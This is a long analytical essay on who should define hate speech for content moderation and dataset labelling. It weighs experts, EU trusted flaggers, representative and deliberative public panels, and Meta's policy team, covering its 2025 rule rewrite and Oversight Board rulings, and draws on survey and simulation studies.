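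Korre and colleagues say that raters who read the deportation tweet differently were not necessarily wrong, because nobody had told them whether to consider political background. An expert can establish what the hashtag refers to, but whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that background should count. The same tweet is easy to classify under the guideline that Hakimi and colleagues gave their crowd workers, because it lists "deportation rhetoric" as one way of portraying immigrants negatively.

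Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the boundaries of isms are fuzzy and want researchers to keep negotiating them with the communities concerned. Their argument therefore implies that experts can know something about the clear cases and the disguised ones, but it leaves open many borderline posts, which are often the ones people fight about.

Cercas Curry and colleagues also limit who can be an expert. They recommend involving feminist scholars, activists and relevant organisations at every stage of labelling, but they think that raters are largely competent only within their own experience, whatever their training. On that view, a white scholar of racism may miss things that a Black rater without a degree would notice. A general panel on hate speech would need different members for different targets, and its members would need to say when a post was outside their competence, an option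 that Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest giving raters. They doubt that any team could recognise every instance.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even a panel that always recognised hate speech would have to explain why its judgement should bind everybody else. The philosopher David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the better ones, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

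His reason is that authority over people needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, and they may suspect that the best-educated share biases nobody has noticed yet. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation the patient needs, but still has to ask permission.

An expert panel may correctly find that a joke depends on a racist stereotype, but that finding doesn't entitle it to decide whether anyone on the platform can tell the joke. The panel could appeal to Raz's argument that a body has authority over people who would follow their own reasons better by obeying it. But the argument applies only if the speaker and the panel are trying to answer the same question. A comedian who knows that a joke uses a stereotype, and thinks it worth telling anyway, doesn't need the panel's knowledge.

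Jason Brennan, a philosopher who is much friendlier to rule by the knowledgeable, argues that people have a right to competent decisions. A defendant can fairly complain about a jury that ignored the evidence, and a user could similarly complain about a moderator who doesn't understand the language of a post. This is a good argument against incompetent moderators, but many people could meet a reasonable standard of competence, and it doesn't show that the most expert of them should decide.

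The objection also has less force against a private forum than against a state, which was Estlund's subject. Members of a small chess forum can leave if they dislike its expert moderators, though a journalist whose whole audience is on one large platform can't leave so easily. The objection applies equally to a targeted community that bases its claim to decide only on what its members know.

Platforms can use expertise without handing over the decision if they divide up the questions, for example by asking what would show that an expert's answer was wrong. If a former gang member says that an emoji means a shooting, platforms can check this against other tweets by the same people. If a lawyer says that a post breaks the law, a court may later rule otherwise. The ruling settles the dispute even if the lawyer had the better argument, because the court has authority as well as knowledge.

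The claim that a platform should tolerate a certain amount of offence to keep discussion open is much harder to test. Researchers can estimate how many people stop posting after they read insults, and how many harmless jokes a stricter rule would remove. These findings should inform the decision, but they don't determine how many jokes are worth losing. Lawyers and scholars of racism have views about that, as other users do, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to impose those views.

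In practice a single label often combines the two kinds of question. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, the expert labels covered five kinds of hate speech, including threats and a residual category for content that fitted none of the other four but that the rater thought should count as hate speech. The experts labelled 50 tweets hateful and put 20 of them in the residual category. A reader of the data can't tell how far those 20 labels reflect the experts' knowledge of misogyny and how far they reflect opinions about what a platform should forbid. The experts who labelled pictures of disabled people for Microsoft at least had a list of specific faults to look for.

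### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

European law gives expert organisations a formal role but leaves the decision to others. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, creates the status of "trusted flagger". An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the act, and must show that it has particular expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and submits its notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

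A notice is a report to a platform that a specific post may be illegal. Platforms must prioritize notices that trusted flaggers submit within their area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. But the platform must still verify that the content is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). If a trusted flagger reported "Deport them all!" as incitement, the platform would have to review that report sooner than an ordinary user's, but could conclude that the post was lawful.

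This is close to the division of questions that Estlund's objection supports. Legislators have already decided what the law allows, and flaggers advise on whether a post meets a legal test. A sexist remark that breaks no law is outside the scheme. The scheme is weakest after the notice arrives, because removing a post may be cheaper for a platform than checking the work of an organisation that a regulator has recognised as expert. If the platform's staff approve such notices automatically, the flagger is deciding what gets removed.

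Trusted flagger status can also turn a community's representatives into recognised experts. Ireland's regulator gave it to the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Jewish organisations disagree about how to define antisemitism, but the council cannot rely on its preferred definition alone, because its notices have to allege a breach of the law.

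Many flaggers have an interest in the content they report. The law requires them to be independent of platforms, but not of governments, industries or causes. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, lists child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a handful of public bodies among the flaggers. A flagger with an interest can still be right. A record company is probably good at recognising its own songs, but it has little reason to check whether someone is using them lawfully.

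The dispute over independence intensified on 27 October 2026, when the Commission proposed a new monitoring centre inside Frontex, the EU's border agency. The centre would watch public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. The Commission says the centre is needed to counter smuggling networks that organise unauthorised border crossings online. In November, 28 rights organisations asked it to withdraw the plan, which they say could undermine the act's safeguards against government overreach. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also objects that Frontex could ask national authorities to order posts taken down (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*).

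Frontex may well know more than most organisations about how smugglers advertise. But people also use social media to criticise Frontex, and to give migrants advice that might look to a border agency like help with an illegal crossing. When Frontex reported a post, the platform would have to distinguish smugglers' advertising from criticism and advice, acting on a notice from an agency with a stake in the decision. This conflict of interest is a stronger objection than doubt about Frontex's competence, because better training would not remove it.

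The trusted flagger scheme grew from more than 70 flaggers in May 2026 to 90, in 22 member states, by 6 November, according to the Commission. In May the Commission published draft guidelines on who should qualify. The draft provides for annual reports by flaggers and for suspending or withdrawing their status, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year. EFF and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 submitted joint comments, as York (2026) reports in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA*. The Frontex plan is still a proposal and would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

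## Should a representative sample of the public decide?

If knowing more about hate speech doesn't entitle experts to rule on it, an obvious alternative is to ask everyone. A platform's speech rules bind all its users, regardless of their group or expertise. The democratic argument is that people who live under the same rules should have an equal say in them.

### An equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends equal votes without assuming that the public is wise. People disagree in good faith about rights, including the right to free speech, and they can't settle the matter by following the correct view because they disagree about which view is correct. Giving everyone an equal vote at least treats nobody's judgement as worth less than anybody else's. The all-affected principle, by contrast, can be used to argue that people with more at stake should count for more.

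Giving everyone an equal say usually leads to majority rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. Treating both options alike is open to dispute when the choice is between leaving a post up and taking it down. Someone who thinks free speech deserves the benefit of the doubt might want two-thirds of voters to agree before a post comes down.

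Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that a law can fairly bind people who opposed it only if they were free to argue against it, so a majority that silences its opponents has less right to expect them to obey. This objection is strong against a ban on calls for less immigration, but much weaker against a ban on telling a stranger that she deserves a punch in the face, because people can oppose any law without saying that.

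Asking everyone is also hard in practice. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes, which included ending such votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company adopted the changes.

In a random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection, so the result doesn't depend on who cared enough to vote. But researchers mostly recruit from panels of volunteers and adjust the sample to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. This corrects for having too many graduates, but not for other differences between people who join survey panels and the rest of the public.

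### Which public?

Before drawing a sample, a platform has to choose the population. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed how much this choice can matter. They asked 13,475 people in ten countries about a post saying that certain people "should be punished" and calling them "filthy animals". Different versions of the post attacked someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, gender, or sexual orientation.

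Overall, 72.4% of respondents wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author. The figure was 82.1% in France and 56.1% in the United States, so a majority vote would have had the same result in both countries. But when the post attacked someone's gender, 83.7% of respondents in South Africa wanted removal or suspension, compared with 47.9% in the United States. Only about 430 Americans saw that version, so the true American figure could easily be above half. Still, a post that a large majority in one country wants removed may split another country about evenly.

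A platform's users also differ from the general public. Theocharis and colleagues found that Facebook users were more likely than other people to support removal or suspension, while X users and heavy users of social media were less likely to. Some of this may be because a survey of current users leaves out people who have already left. X's user base in the European Union fell by more than 10.5% between its October 2024 report and its 2025 report, and news coverage suggests that many of those who left objected to toxic rhetoric and weak moderation.

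A sample of the whole world would include people who have never used the platform, and Americans would make up only about 4% of it. It would also let citizens of countries that imprison people for homosexuality help decide whether insults to gay people count as harmful. The ten-country study can't show how such a vote would turn out, because all ten countries are democracies. A platform could instead let each country's public decide what counts as harmful there, but then a French user and an American user in the same conversation might see different posts.

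### What publics want removed

For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues asked 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans in early 2019 to act as moderators and judge eight invented posts each. The posts attacked women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right, and ranged from mild discrimination to calls for killing. Participants could choose several penalties for each post.

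Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts, and Germans on 37%. Both publics preferred deleting a post to punishing its author. They chose a permanent ban for 11% to 12% of posts and a prison sentence for 2% to 4%. Germans wanted a fine for 21% of posts and Americans for 9%, possibly because German courts fine people for insults and incitement.

The content of a post affected participants' judgments far more than who wrote it or whom it targeted. Support for platform action was 55 percentage points higher for the most violent posts than for mildly discriminatory ones. On a 100-point scale, participants rated posts about Muslim immigrants 7 points more hateful than posts about conservatives, and posts about women 4 points more hateful. People who had been targets of hate speech were no more likely than others to want penalties.

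Participants wanted some penalty for 84% of the most violent posts in the United States and 90% in Germany. Munzert therefore overstated the disagreement about extreme cases when he said in a University of Mannheim press release that "there is no social consensus" on which generally accepted decisions could rest. His description is fair for many of the other cases. No more than 52% of participants in either country wanted the platform to delete "Women should be punched in the face".

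Munzert and colleagues conclude that such inconsistent judgements are a problematic gold standard for automated moderation. This is a weaker objection to descriptive labelling, because if 52% of people would remove a post and 48% would leave it up, that split is an accurate measure of a divided public. The developer still has to decide what a classifier should do with that post.

Three of the researchers behind the ten-country study had earlier helped run two sets of American experiments on toxic speech, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants. Each participant read one post and chose whether the platform should leave it alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend its author. Some posts only criticized their target, while others were uncivil, intolerant or threatening.

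In the first set, the target was an LGBTQ person, a billionaire or a Christian driving a pickup truck. Across all the attacks, 58.2% of participants wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ, 36% when it was the Christian driver and 21.4% when it was the billionaire. About 52% chose removal or suspension for a threat to punch the LGBTQ person in the face, but only about 14% did when the threat was against the driver. About half of the participants would have done nothing, not even add a label, about intolerant posts such as "go elsewhere, your kind is not welcome here". Democrats are more likely to want moderation and were overrepresented in the sample, so support for moderation among all Americans was probably even lower.

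The second set used Democrats and Republicans as targets. Compared with mild criticism, threats raised support for some action by 52 percentage points, while incivility and intolerance raised it by 21 to 22 points. Neither party's supporters demanded significantly more protection for their own side. But Munzert and colleagues found that Americans were harsher on attacks against their own ideological camp and more tolerant of attacks from it, so the evidence on political favouritism is mixed.

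The difference between the LGBTQ person and the truck driver is a problem for anyone who wants the public to label posts one at a time, because voters with an equal say still treated the two targets unequally. Some voters may reasonably have thought that a threat against an LGBTQ person was more likely to lead to violence. But a written rule against threats would normally protect both targets, and the same public might well have voted for such a rule. Most people in the ten countries, Americans included, want platforms to restrict physical threats, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025). A platform that asks the public to write general rules may therefore reach different decisions from one that asks it to judge individual posts.

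### Small groups in a large sample

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of twelve has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including no members of the group and a 34% chance of including exactly one. A panel would need 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the public. The margin of error for the share of the group who object to a post is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. If 60% of the 50 objected, the share in the whole group could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Researchers could reduce the margin to 5 points by surveying about 7,700 people, or by recruiting extra members of the group.

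Measuring the group's view more precisely doesn't give it more influence, though. Suppose the group is 5% of the population and 30% of everyone else objects to a post. The share of the whole population that objects is 29% if 10% of the group objects and 33% if 90% does, so a majority vote leaves the post up either way. Recruiting extra members of the group doesn't change this if researchers then weight the answers to match the population, because the group still has 5% of the vote.

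Under majority rule, a small group can still decide the outcome when everyone else divides almost evenly, and outsiders may vote to protect it, as many participants did for the LGBTQ target. But the group depends on those outsiders to recognise the harm. If they miss an insult that most members of the group would see, using a larger representative sample will not correct the mistake.

### Changing who moderates

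Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, estimated how changing the mix of moderators affects different groups. They used 501,540 judgements of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, made by 16,221 Americans whom earlier researchers had hired through Mechanical Turk. The comments were chosen to include many that were likely to be toxic or to divide opinion. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether the site should allow it, remove it or decide according to context. Only 15.4% of the answers called for removal.

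The table compares people who judged the same comments, after adjusting for age, education and politics. An odds figure above 1 means the first group was more likely to want a comment removed. LGB stands for lesbian, gay or bisexual.

| Groups compared | Difference in toxicity rating (0 to 4) | Odds of wanting removal |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.03 | 1.2 |
| Asian and White | −0.02 | 1.3 |
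| Black and White | +0.30 | 1.6 |
| Hispanic and White | +0.08 | 1.2 |
| LGB and non-LGB | +0.28 | 1.1 |

Seeing toxicity and wanting it removed are evidently different things. Women found the comments very slightly less toxic than men did but were more likely to want them removed. LGB respondents found them noticeably more toxic but were only a little more likely to want them removed. Among people who gave a comment the same toxicity rating, LGB respondents were less likely than others to ask for removal, with odds about 0.7 times as high. (Chen and Lee's text says that Asian respondents wanted the most removal, but the regression results behind the table put Black respondents first.)

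A platform that removes every comment its raters score above a toxicity threshold may therefore not be doing what they want. It could remove many comments that LGB raters find unpleasant but would rather leave up.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 respondents, with 2,000 runs for each mix of people they chose. In each run, they drew a team with that mix and took all the comments that anyone on the team had rated. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it, and that person's recorded answer decided whether the comment stayed. They calculated how far the average toxicity of the remaining comments had fallen according to each group's own ratings, and they call this fall the group's protection.

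As men's share of the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. With few LGB moderators, LGB users' protection was about 10%, compared with 18% for everyone else, and the two were equal only when LGB people made up about 40% of the moderators. Black users had the least protection under almost every mix except those dominated by Black moderators, where their protection reached nearly 30%. When removing a comment required the agreement of at least three of five moderators, LGB users' protection matched everyone else's at about 70% LGB moderators, and Black users' protection matched White users' at about 60% Black moderators.

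A team that matched the American population gave women slightly more protection than men (17.5% and 14.9%). A team that matched Reddit's volunteer moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, gave women less protection than men (12.1% and 15.0%). LGB users had less protection than others in both cases, and Black users had less than any other racial group.

Some of this pattern comes from the method. A typical comment had only about five ratings, so often just one came from an LGB person. People tend to remove what they find toxic. If the LGB person is the moderator, their rating is also the comment's entire LGB score. If one of the other four is the moderator, their rating is a quarter of the non-LGB score and no part of the LGB score. A mostly non-LGB team would therefore seem to protect non-LGB users better even if sexual orientation had no effect on anyone's judgement.

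The results for Hispanic users suggest that this problem is large for the smallest groups. Only 12% of the comments had any rating from a Hispanic respondent, and fewer than 1% had two. Replacing the nationally representative team with one that matched either Reddit's moderators or people with moderating experience cut Hispanic users' protection by 11 to 12 percentage points. When Chen and Lee used a model to estimate how respondents would have judged comments they hadn't rated, the same changes cut that protection by only 3 to 4 points.

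The gaps for Black and LGB users remained in this second version under all seven decision rules that Chen and Lee tried, so the gaps are probably real. Their size is less certain because the researchers had adjusted the model's estimates to fit each group's recorded link between toxicity ratings and removals, which may have carried over some of the original problem. The measure of protection also doesn't count the harmless comments that a strict team removes.

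If the 40% figure is roughly right, LGB people would need almost seven times their share of the population to get equal protection. That share is about 6% in the survey Chen and Lee used. Defenders of an equal say can reply that equal votes never guaranteed equal results. But people who think a platform owes everyone the same protection from abuse will want more than a representative sample, such as extra weight for some votes.

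### What deliberation adds

An ordinary survey records the opinions people already have, including opinions on questions they have never thought about. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed Deliberative Polling in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Researchers survey a representative sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and put questions to experts, and then survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider the issue properly.

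Meta has used the method for its Community Forums. The largest, in December 2022, concerned bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in members-only spaces. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries deliberated over a weekend in 23 languages. They considered 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, so researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from other changes.

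Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for acting against the creators of spaces with repeated bullying rose from 57% to 67%, and for making them take a course in moderation from 67% to 78%. Participants were less keen on harsher measures. After deliberation, 43% wanted platforms to remove such spaces and 45% wanted to ban their creators from making more, up 4 to 7 points. Deliberation seems to have made people more willing to support action in general, but most still did not support the harshest penalties.

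Participants' scores on the factual questions also rose by about 10 percentage points. But people who learn from briefing materials depend on whoever writes them. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, Americans who first read about civil liberties groups campaigning against online censorship were 7 percentage points more likely to want no action by the platform. For Meta's forum, outside advisers checked the materials for neutrality, and more than 80% of participants thought the issue guide was balanced, though participants may not notice when an option is missing.

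Deliberation also depends on who is in each group. Meta's forums use groups of 8 to 10 people. If researchers form the groups at random, 60% to 66% of them will have no member of a community that makes up 5% of the sample. Most participants would then discuss harassment without hearing from anyone in that community, although Mansbridge thinks shared experience matters most in deliberation. Organisers could spread members across the groups or invite some as expert speakers, but a small community wouldn't have enough members for every group.

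Harris (2022), in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, said the participants' recommendations were non-binding and promised that Meta would publish a response explaining any action it took. Meta credits the forum with a direct role in one new feature, "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds, although the forum's main question was about members-only spaces. At the end of the weekend, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

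Later forums were smaller and moved away from harmful content. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed principles for generative AI. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents their views as a complement to expert advice. Meta held forums on AI agents in 2024, with 887 people in five countries, and in 2025, with 503 people in India and the United States. The public gets a say only on the topics Meta chooses, and none of its forums dealt with the company's January 2025 decision to end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

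In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The group was varied, but it was not a representative sample of the world because everyone in it could read English. Without any group discussion, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings.

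To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the document. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have interpreted it differently.

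Researchers used a reasoning model to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The reviewers clarified the rule on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political material tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI says they also weighed risks that participants hadn't considered, such as manipulation on a mass scale. Participants judged one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to consider the effect of millions of people making the same request. In a deliberative forum, they could have discussed that problem and then judged the prompts again. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the changes reflected what they had meant.

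## What happens when a platform's policy team decides?

OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec but left the final decisions to its own staff. Social media companies mostly work in a similar way. They use prescriptive labelling on a very large scale, where a policy team writes the rules on harmful content, contractors and software apply them, and auditors check whether the labels follow the rules.

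### How a rule becomes a label

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, a Polish political party posted an image attacking the EU's migration pact. The text used a form of *murzyn*, a word for Black people that some Poles find offensive and others defend. Meta left the post up. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated in 2025) explains how the company decides whether such a word is a slur. Regional teams study how people use the word on the platform and what it means locally. Once a year, and around elections and crises, operations staff review each region's list of slurs and suggest words to add or drop. Policy staff then review the suggestions and consult outside experts.

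A moderator who sees *murzyn* in a post therefore doesn't have to judge how offensive it is. If the word is on the Polish list, the moderator only checks for an exception, such as a writer who uses the word about themselves or quotes it to condemn it.

The company also has to check that moderators follow its rules. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described how a Facebook contractor in Arizona did this. Auditors reviewed a sample of the posts each moderator had judged, and the target was for 95% of their decisions to match. One moderator complained that a decision to allow an obvious heroin sale would count as correct if the auditor made the same mistake.

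Even when a moderator and an auditor both read a rule correctly, their agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. A German post from the same election campaign told people to stop coming to Germany because it needed no more "gang-rape specialists". Meta bans the most severe attacks on a group only if they clearly target more than half of its members. Posts about "some" or "lots of" migrants, or an unclear number of them, can stay up. A moderator who allowed the German post on that basis would have passed an audit. But a majority of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, later ruled that the post added to the risk of violence and discrimination, and required Meta to take it down.

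### Reasons to trust a policy team, and reasons not to

A written rule can apply equally to cases that people instinctively judge differently, such as the threats against the LGBTQ person and the truck driver in the American experiments. Auditors can then find moderators who enforce the rule for one target but not the other.

Users can also read a published rule before they post, but they can't look up what three raters will think. The published rules don't cover everything, though. The Board asked Meta to reverse its presumption about unclear numbers by changing its internal guidance, which ordinary users don't see.

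Scale is another common argument for letting policy teams decide. Meta's systems automatically blocked 35 million pieces of content in the six months before January 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. No citizens' panel could have read them all. This is an argument for using rules and software, but a panel could write the definition that the software applies, just as a policy team does.

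A company is at least easier to hold responsible than a crowd of anonymous raters, such as the 16,221 people whose judgements Chen and Lee studied, because it can be asked to explain its decisions. In December 2025, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) wrote to ask Meta why it had stopped automatically removing antisemitic content that clearly broke its rules. They attached examples that users had reported and that Meta had left up after reviewing them twice.

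The same exposure makes a policy team vulnerable to pressure, because politicians who can question a company can also threaten it. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, President-elect Donald Trump said the changes were "probably" due to threats he had made to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (CNN, 2025). Trump had an interest in claiming the credit, but users can't easily rule out his account.

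A platform has commercial reasons both to leave harmful posts up and to remove them. Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project, argues in WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* that threats and abuse keep people scrolling past advertisements, and that a company saves money by moderating less. But advertisers usually don't want their brands to appear beside hateful posts. These incentives have little to do with how badly a post hurts the people it targets.

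The policy team also has no mandate from the people it governs. Facebook ended its binding user votes in 2012, and Meta's Community Forums only give advice. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, so most can't vote for the American politicians who press the company to change its rules.

### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The new policy still banned slurs in general, as well as Blackface and Holocaust denial, according to Fortune (2025). But it now allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta could previously have removed such comments, CNN (2025) reported. The policy also let users argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender, and no longer banned the claim that a protected group doesn't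 or shouldn't exist.

Suppose someone posted "Gay people are mentally ill" that week. A moderator following the rules would have taken it down on 6 January and left it up on 8 January. Neither the post's meaning nor gay people's view of it had changed. Any reference label Meta had recorded for such a post under the old rule was now wrong, even though the rater had applied that rule correctly.

Meta also removed a sentence explaining that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the two versions and found that the rewrite cut every mention of the offline violence that might follow hate speech. That made the policy harder to challenge on its own terms. Critics could previously argue that a new exception would cause the harm the policy existed to prevent.

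Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, defended the changes by saying the company had been over-enforcing its rules and limiting legitimate political debate. Zuckerberg said that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. The digital rights group EFF initially welcomed the plan to reduce these mistakes, partly because automated errors had removed a lot of LGBTQ+ content. Wrongful removals are a good reason to enforce the rules more accurately, but they don't justify allowing posts that Meta had been removing on purpose.

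Zuckerberg also argued that restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (quoted in OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta*). He supported this claim about public opinion by saying that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point". An election is a poor measure of what voters think about one speech rule. These elections were also American, while Meta applied the new rules worldwide at once. The company could have put the question to one of its Community Forums, but it did not.

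Meta also argued that people should be able to post what they can say "on TV or the floor of Congress". This has some merit, because users can hardly discuss a debate if they may not repeat what the legislators said. But a rule based on that principle would allow insults to every group, and the new permission covers only insults about gender and sexual orientation. EFF welcomed the announcement before seeing the rewritten policy, then criticised Meta two days later for applying its supposed standard selectively.

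It is still unclear whom Meta consulted. Axios asked who had taken part inside and outside the company, and when Meta had developed the policy, but a representative declined to answer (*Meta's new policies open gate to hate*, 2025). Groups that speak for the people affected objected afterwards. Kayyali (2025) wrote that Meta had designed the policy specifically to allow more hateful content about transgender people, immigrants and women. The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD objected to Meta's use of the word "transgenderism" in explaining the new permission, because the word presents being transgender as an ideology. GLAAD and two other organisations later asked Meta for an independent review of the changes and a role for civil society in future policy decisions.

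### What the Oversight Board could do about it

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020. Its members, now 20 experts from around the world, make binding decisions about individual posts. They can only recommend changes to the rules, but Meta has to respond, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains. Meta funds the Board through a trust meant to protect its independence. TechEconomy put the funding at $35 million or more a year through 2027.

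The Board first commented on the rewrite in April 2025, when it decided 11 cases. It unanimously required Meta to remove three posts that advocated violence during the British riots of 2024. A majority let Meta keep two posts that misgendered identifiable transgender people, because the posts concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence. The rewrite did not affect the outcome of any case, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*.

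The Board did object to how Meta had made the changes. The company had announced them "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had not published any assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects, particularly on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report on its progress every six months. It also wanted Meta to replace "discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" with "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation", because rules need neutral wording to be legitimate.

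Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* called the decision on the two posts disastrous and repeated GLAAD's remark that it was ironic to allow anti-trans posts while telling Meta to drop an anti-trans word. But the two positions are compatible, because a user may take sides in a debate, while the company that writes the rules for both sides has a duty to be fair to them.

In response to the recommendations, Meta agreed to involve civil society groups earlier in its yearly review of slur lists, and began to assess whether *murzyn* belonged on the Polish list. It refused to reverse the presumption that protects posts like the German one, because users would then have to explain how many people they meant. Meta said it had assessed the risks of the January changes in advance and had taken account of safeguards such as user reports. It promised only to consider whether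 the assessment and six-monthly reports the Board wanted were feasible.

In March 2026 Meta was still "assessing feasibility" of replacing the word "transgenderism", according to GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026). It also still allowed users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill. Changing one word can't be technically difficult, so Meta is probably reluctant to do it. The concession on slur lists lets outside groups help apply the definition of harm, but Meta still controls the definition.

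The Oversight Board has continued to overrule Meta on individual posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for instance, it required the company to remove a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. Such a ruling applies to one video, and perhaps to identical copies, but other users can still rely on the rule Meta wrote.

### The duty to assess risks in EU law

European law goes further than the Board can. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create there. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression and non-discrimination. A platform must consider how its rules and moderation contribute to these risks. A decision to let users call gay people mentally ill could belong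 in the assessment because of its effect on discrimination, even where that speech is lawful.

Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These measures can include changing its rules or how it enforces them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking either article.

Neither article expressly requires a platform to consult the people affected. The request to do so is in recital 90, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the act's purpose. It says platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and by the measures taken to reduce those risks. Where appropriate, platforms should also involve representatives of those groups, users, independent experts and civil society organisations. The recital lists surveys, focus groups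 and round tables as possible methods.

Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Commission could therefore argue that an assessment of discrimination was inadequate because the platform had not consulted the people at risk, but it would have to show a breach of Article 34 or 35. Article 42 requires platforms to publish information about any consultations they held for these purposes, so a platform that held none has nothing to publish, though the omission may embarrass it.

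It is also unclear when a platform must assess a rule change. It must assess the risks every year and before it introduces "functionalities" that are likely to have a critical impact on them. That term clearly covers a new button but may not cover a rewritten rule. If it doesn't, a company could change its definition of hate speech in January and assess the consequences months later.

### Counting hateful comments under Meta's own rules

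Assessing the consequences of a platform's decision means counting harmful posts, and every count depends on which posts are labeled harmful. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm (Christopher, *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*), published *Safety Off*. In its summary, CCDH reports that violent threats and hate against elected officials quadrupled on Facebook after Meta reduced enforcement.

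The researchers studied the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. They collected nearly 8 million comments on these politicians' posts from the six months before and after the changes. They used OpenAI's language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 to identify comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying. Hateful conduct included racist, sexist and homophobic slurs and harmful stereotypes about a politician's race, religion or other characteristics, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026).

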